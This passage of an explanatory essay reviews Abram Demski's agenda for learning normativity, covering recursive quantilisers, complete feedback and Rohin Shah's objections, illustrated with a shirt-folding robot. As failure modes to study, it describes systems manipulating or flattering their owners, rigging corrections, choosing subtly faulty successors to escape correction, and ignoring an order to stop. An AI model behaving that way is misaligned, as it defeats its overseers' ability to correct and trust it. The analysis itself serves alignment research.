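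The robot also has to generalise from objections, and standard probability theory doesn't make it do so. Suppose it considers three hypotheses about good service: folding well (50%), complimenting the owner (30%) and complimenting guests (20%). If the owner rules out complimenting guests, the usual calculation rescales the other two to add up to 100%. Folding well rises to 62.5% and complimenting the owner to 37.5%, so an objection to one kind of flattery makes the other kind more probable.

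Demski finds the same problem in Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of prediction that covers every possible program. Deleting one bad program makes similar programs more probable. A person who understood the owner's point would instead become more suspicious of both compliments.

### Sharing lessons between levels

People can comment on only a few levels, so the system has to apply what it learns at one level to the others. For example, "don't believe something just because it makes your job easier" is good advice for folding, interpreting praise and choosing between interpretations. Demski suggests Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, as a starting rule for almost every level. His *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) argues that if the system didn't apply lessons across levels, the higher levels would stay so uncertain that it could hardly learn at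 the lower ones.

Sharing works only as far as the levels are alike. Suppose quick decisions serve the robot well at levels 1 and 2, where it can see creases and ask about preferences. It may then also decide quickly at level 4, where a mistake changes how it reads every later remark. If nobody gives feedback at level 4, nothing will reveal the error. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's robot failed in a similar way when it watered cacti in the half of the room where it saw no rewards.

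Byrnes suggested in a comment that people may already have all the levels in one place. He wrote that in human thinking, thoughts about things, thoughts about those thoughts and so on are mixed together in a single learned system and share the same format. He had expected Demski to say that the hard part was seeing inside that system.

Demski replied that transparency is a challenge, but that his problem would remain even with perfect tools for reading the system's thoughts. He needs the system to accept feedback of every type, but not to sort its thoughts into levels. The difficulty is calculating the update. A hypothesis may include a claim about which hypotheses deserve trust, so the system's trust in it can depend on how much the system already trusts it. Every new observation would then change both the system's trust in its hypotheses and the basis for that trust. Demski told another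 reader that it was quite unclear how this should work.

Byrnes's observation makes the agenda more plausible, because people seem to take criticism of their reasoning without a separate supervisor for each level. But in his model of the brain, hardwired circuits help calculate the reward that shapes these thoughts. If that model is right, people are an example of mixed levels that still depend on a fixed source of feedback.

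### Quantilisers that choose quantilisers

Demski's first design uses *quantilisers*. A quantiliser starts with a trusted distribution of actions, ranks the actions with a value function, and picks at random from the best-rated fraction q. (The value function here is any rule that scores options, whether or not it predicts reward.)

Suppose the robot's trusted distribution is the folds that people ordinarily use, and one in 1,000 of these ruins the shirt. The robot picks at random from the best-rated 10%. In the worst case, the value function puts every ruinous fold in that 10%, and the chance of picking one is 0.001/0.1, or 1%. In general, if the trusted distribution has a probability c of catastrophe and the quantiliser picks from the top fraction q, its risk is at most c/q. A robot that always used its top-rated fold would have no such limit, because that fold might ruin the shirt.

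A single quantiliser still needs somebody to supply its value function and trusted distribution. In the recursive version, other quantilisers supply them. *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), Demski's revised design, does this with question-answering systems. People can ask such a system how to fold a shirt, but also how to judge other question-answering systems and which ones would make a safe set to choose from. The ideal procedure is:

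1. People provide a trusted distribution of systems and a simple rule that scores each system against all the feedback so far, taken literally.
2. A quantiliser picks systems from the best-rated fraction.
3. Two of these, drawn independently, provide the inputs for the next round. One gives a new scoring rule and the other a new trusted distribution.
4. The rounds continue until another one would leave the distribution of systems unchanged.

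The result is a fixed point, like those of the toy interpreter, except that it is a distribution of systems. The judge is always drawn separately, so no system judges itself.

Demski wants the design to combine *robust listening*, meaning the system can never ignore people entirely, with *arbitrary reinterpretation*, meaning it can completely revise what their feedback meant. These aims conflict, because a robot with unlimited freedom to reinterpret could decide that "stop" was a joke. The ideal procedure always applies feedback literally in the first round. If the owner objects to hidden shirts, that round can mark down every system that hides shirts or fails to penalise hiding them. Later rounds can interpret the feedback more subtly, but they start from systems that passed the literal test.

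#### What goes wrong

The revision fixed a flaw in the first version, where feedback reached only the end result. A harmful system at the start could choose harmless-looking successors with subtle faults, then disappear before people saw the result and could correct the original system.

The limit on risk rises with each round if the output of one round becomes the trusted distribution for the next. With c at 0.1% and q at 10%, the limit is 1% after one round, 10% after two and 100% after three. Demski hopes that later rounds would get better at recognising catastrophes. If the first round carried a 1% risk and each later round carried half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below 2%. He doesn't know how to show that the risk would fall this fast.

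Random errors can also accumulate. Demski notes that if either input to a round is poor enough, the output will be poor. Suppose a system is sound only if both of the systems that supplied its inputs were. If 99% are sound at first, 98% are sound after one round, but only about 8% after eight. The decline would reverse only if a sound input made up for an unsound one more than half the time.

There are also many fixed points. A set of systems that value flattery, and choose successors that value flattery, can be as consistent as a set that values honesty, so the starting distribution must already lean strongly towards the right fixed point. By the end of the essay, Demski suspects that quantilisers are the wrong place to begin.

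### Can people give feedback about feedback?

Rohin Shah, who reviewed both essays for the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that people could give good feedback at high levels. He argued that people thinking abstractly often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. An owner can easily see that a collar is creased, but may have no useful opinion on how the robot should compare methods of interpreting praise.

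Demski agreed that this was a significant barrier, but said the system should be able to use feedback at any level without needing it at every level. Shah then asked what would be lost by stopping at level 5 if people could say nothing useful at level 6. Demski answered that the system should work out what people would say if they had more working memory. It could, for instance, assume that people usually approve of the ways they reason, while learning from cases where they don't. An owner who always checks a shirt twice probably thinks this is sensible, but an owner who snaps at the robot when tired may not approve of snapping.

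This reply makes the higher levels depend on guesses about what people would endorse, and those guesses are hardest to check where people have the least to say. The agenda might still work, but the reply doesn't show that it would.

#### Does the order of feedback matter?

Shah also posed a dilemma. If early feedback affects how the system interprets later feedback, a bad start could lock in a bad interpretation. If the order of feedback makes no difference, the system can't get better at interpreting it.

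Demski's solution is to keep all the feedback and restart training whenever more arrives. After each restart, the system first interprets the whole record literally, then uses the result to reinterpret it more carefully, and repeats. The interpretation improves with each round, and the order in which the remarks arrived doesn't matter. Shah was not sure he understood why the first few remarks could no longer lock in an interpretation, and they didn't discuss it further. The argument seems sound for the ideal version, because the first round uses all the feedback at once.

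Demski accepts that restarting after every remark would be impractical. An owner who makes 20 remarks a day will make 73,000 in ten years. A robot that reread the whole record after each one would read about 2.7 billion remarks, even if each restart took only one round. Restarting monthly would reduce this to about 4.4 million, but the robot could act on a misreading for up to a month after the owner had corrected it.

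#### Is a fixed interpretation good enough?

Shah objected more broadly that the agenda may ask for more than anyone needs. A simple, fixed training method can produce a system with a subtle understanding of people. For example, training a language model on comparisons between answers can teach it to follow instructions sensibly. Developers could use methods that are good enough for today's systems, watch for failures and improve them as systems become more capable. They could also restrict a system to a list of approved situations and expand the list over time.

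Demski doubts that any fixed interpretation would keep working for a sufficiently capable learner. One of his examples is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that people choose better options more often. The Bradley–Terry formula for training reward models makes this assumption for pairs. If a hurried owner picks the worse of two folds 70% of the time, training will score the worse fold higher by the logarithm of 0.7/0.3, about 0.85, and more comparisons will make the robot more certain of the wrong ranking.

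That example shows a real error in a fixed rule, though the developers could find and fix it themselves. Shah and Demski disagree about whether people will notice such errors in time. Shah expects that people can inspect and test a system moderately more capable than themselves. Demski worries that people might underestimate how capable the system is, and that it could already be influencing them by then.

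### Complete feedback and later work

Demski returned to these questions in his sequence of posts *Pointing at Normativity*. One post, *Complete Feedback*, sets quantilisers aside and makes the simpler proposal that people should be able to give feedback on anything in the system, including its hypotheses. Feedback in ordinary reinforcement learning is incomplete because people can send only rewards, and no reward counts against the hypothesis that "good" means whatever gets rewarded.

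Complete feedback would let people reject that hypothesis directly. The system would accept all past feedback but would not trust every kind of feedback it expects in future. People should train it to distrust any feedback it would receive only because it had manipulated them. Uninfluenceable learning has a similar purpose, but here the system learns which feedback is legitimate.

Demski doesn't yet know how to remove the incentive to manipulate people without creating an incentive to ignore them. A robot that learns to ignore praise from a flattered owner might also decide that an angry owner's order to stop is illegitimate, and change itself so that it no longer listens.

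A later post compares beliefs to prices in a betting market. A perfectly reliable observation is like a trader with unlimited money, who can set the price of a claim and hold it there. Most evidence is more like a trader with a limited budget, who moves the price but can lose money and influence if other evidence contradicts it. In these terms, a hardwired teacher has unlimited money. Demski would give that power to very few sources, such as mathematical proof, and let fallible ones, such as intuitions, compete.

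MATS's page *Abram Demski* describes his recent research on when people can justifiably trust AI, which begins with the simpler case of an agent that has to trust itself. It also says that nobody can prove a system safe without making assumptions, so a safety argument has to state them. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), his first paper on the subject gave an agent special actions that changed the agent in known ways. The second allowed any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning, which is closer to the situation of a robot whose every conversation may affect what it learns. He hopes soon to have a mathematical account of *corrigibility*, a system's openness to correction, that still works when the system's concepts change. He had also found someone interested in running experiments on his machine-learning ideas.

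### Permanent error or nothing to return to

The toy interpreter can illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of a hardwired teacher. Suppose the interpreter correctly scores a sarcastic "nice work" at −1, while a learned teacher scores it at −0.4. If each moves a tenth of the way towards the other at every encounter, their scores converge on −0.7. They then agree, so neither corrects the other, and both can drift.

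If we add a hardwired detector that occasionally corrects the teacher but wrongly scores sarcasm at −0.9, both levels will end up at −0.9 after any disturbance and never reach the correct score of −1. Most designers would accept a permanent error of 0.1 for this remark, but they would reject a detector that scored sarcasm at +0.9, even though it would be just as stable.

When training restarts, Demski's design keeps its starting distribution, the literal scoring rule and the record of human feedback. The reviewers make the related point that the result of any system judging its own learning would depend heavily on its starting assumptions, and that two such systems might not arrive at the same norms. So the design still has a fixed part, but in a different place. Its advantage is that people can keep adding to the record, whereas nothing the owner says will change a hardwired smile detector.

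One reader of *Learning Normativity* proposed keeping a different assumption fixed, that people are trying to tell the system something. If the owner says only "nice collar" about a shirt, the robot can infer that the rest is less nice, because otherwise the owner would have praised the whole shirt. Demski thought this would tie the system permanently to one model of communication. The reader suggested that the system could treat its own source code as another message from people, and so recognise mistakes in it, but agreed that there was almost no theory to support this.

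Armstrong and colleagues warned that openness to correction also encourages rigging. If the owner can correct how the robot interprets praise, the robot may gain by influencing that correction, and its influence would affect far more than one shirt. If the robot relies on a smile detector that nobody can retrain, it has no correction to influence, although it can still try to make people smile.

The learner can't correct errors in a hardwired teacher, but the maker can. The maker can find a faulty detector by testing it on polite smiles, then replace it in a software update. This is a reason to prefer fixed parts that are simple enough to test and that people can replace from outside. The approach works less well for judgements such as whether praise was sincere, because there is no simple test and the maker may make the same mistake as the detector. For those judgements, the more useful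 lesson from Demski's agenda is to keep the original remarks so that a better interpreter can reread them.
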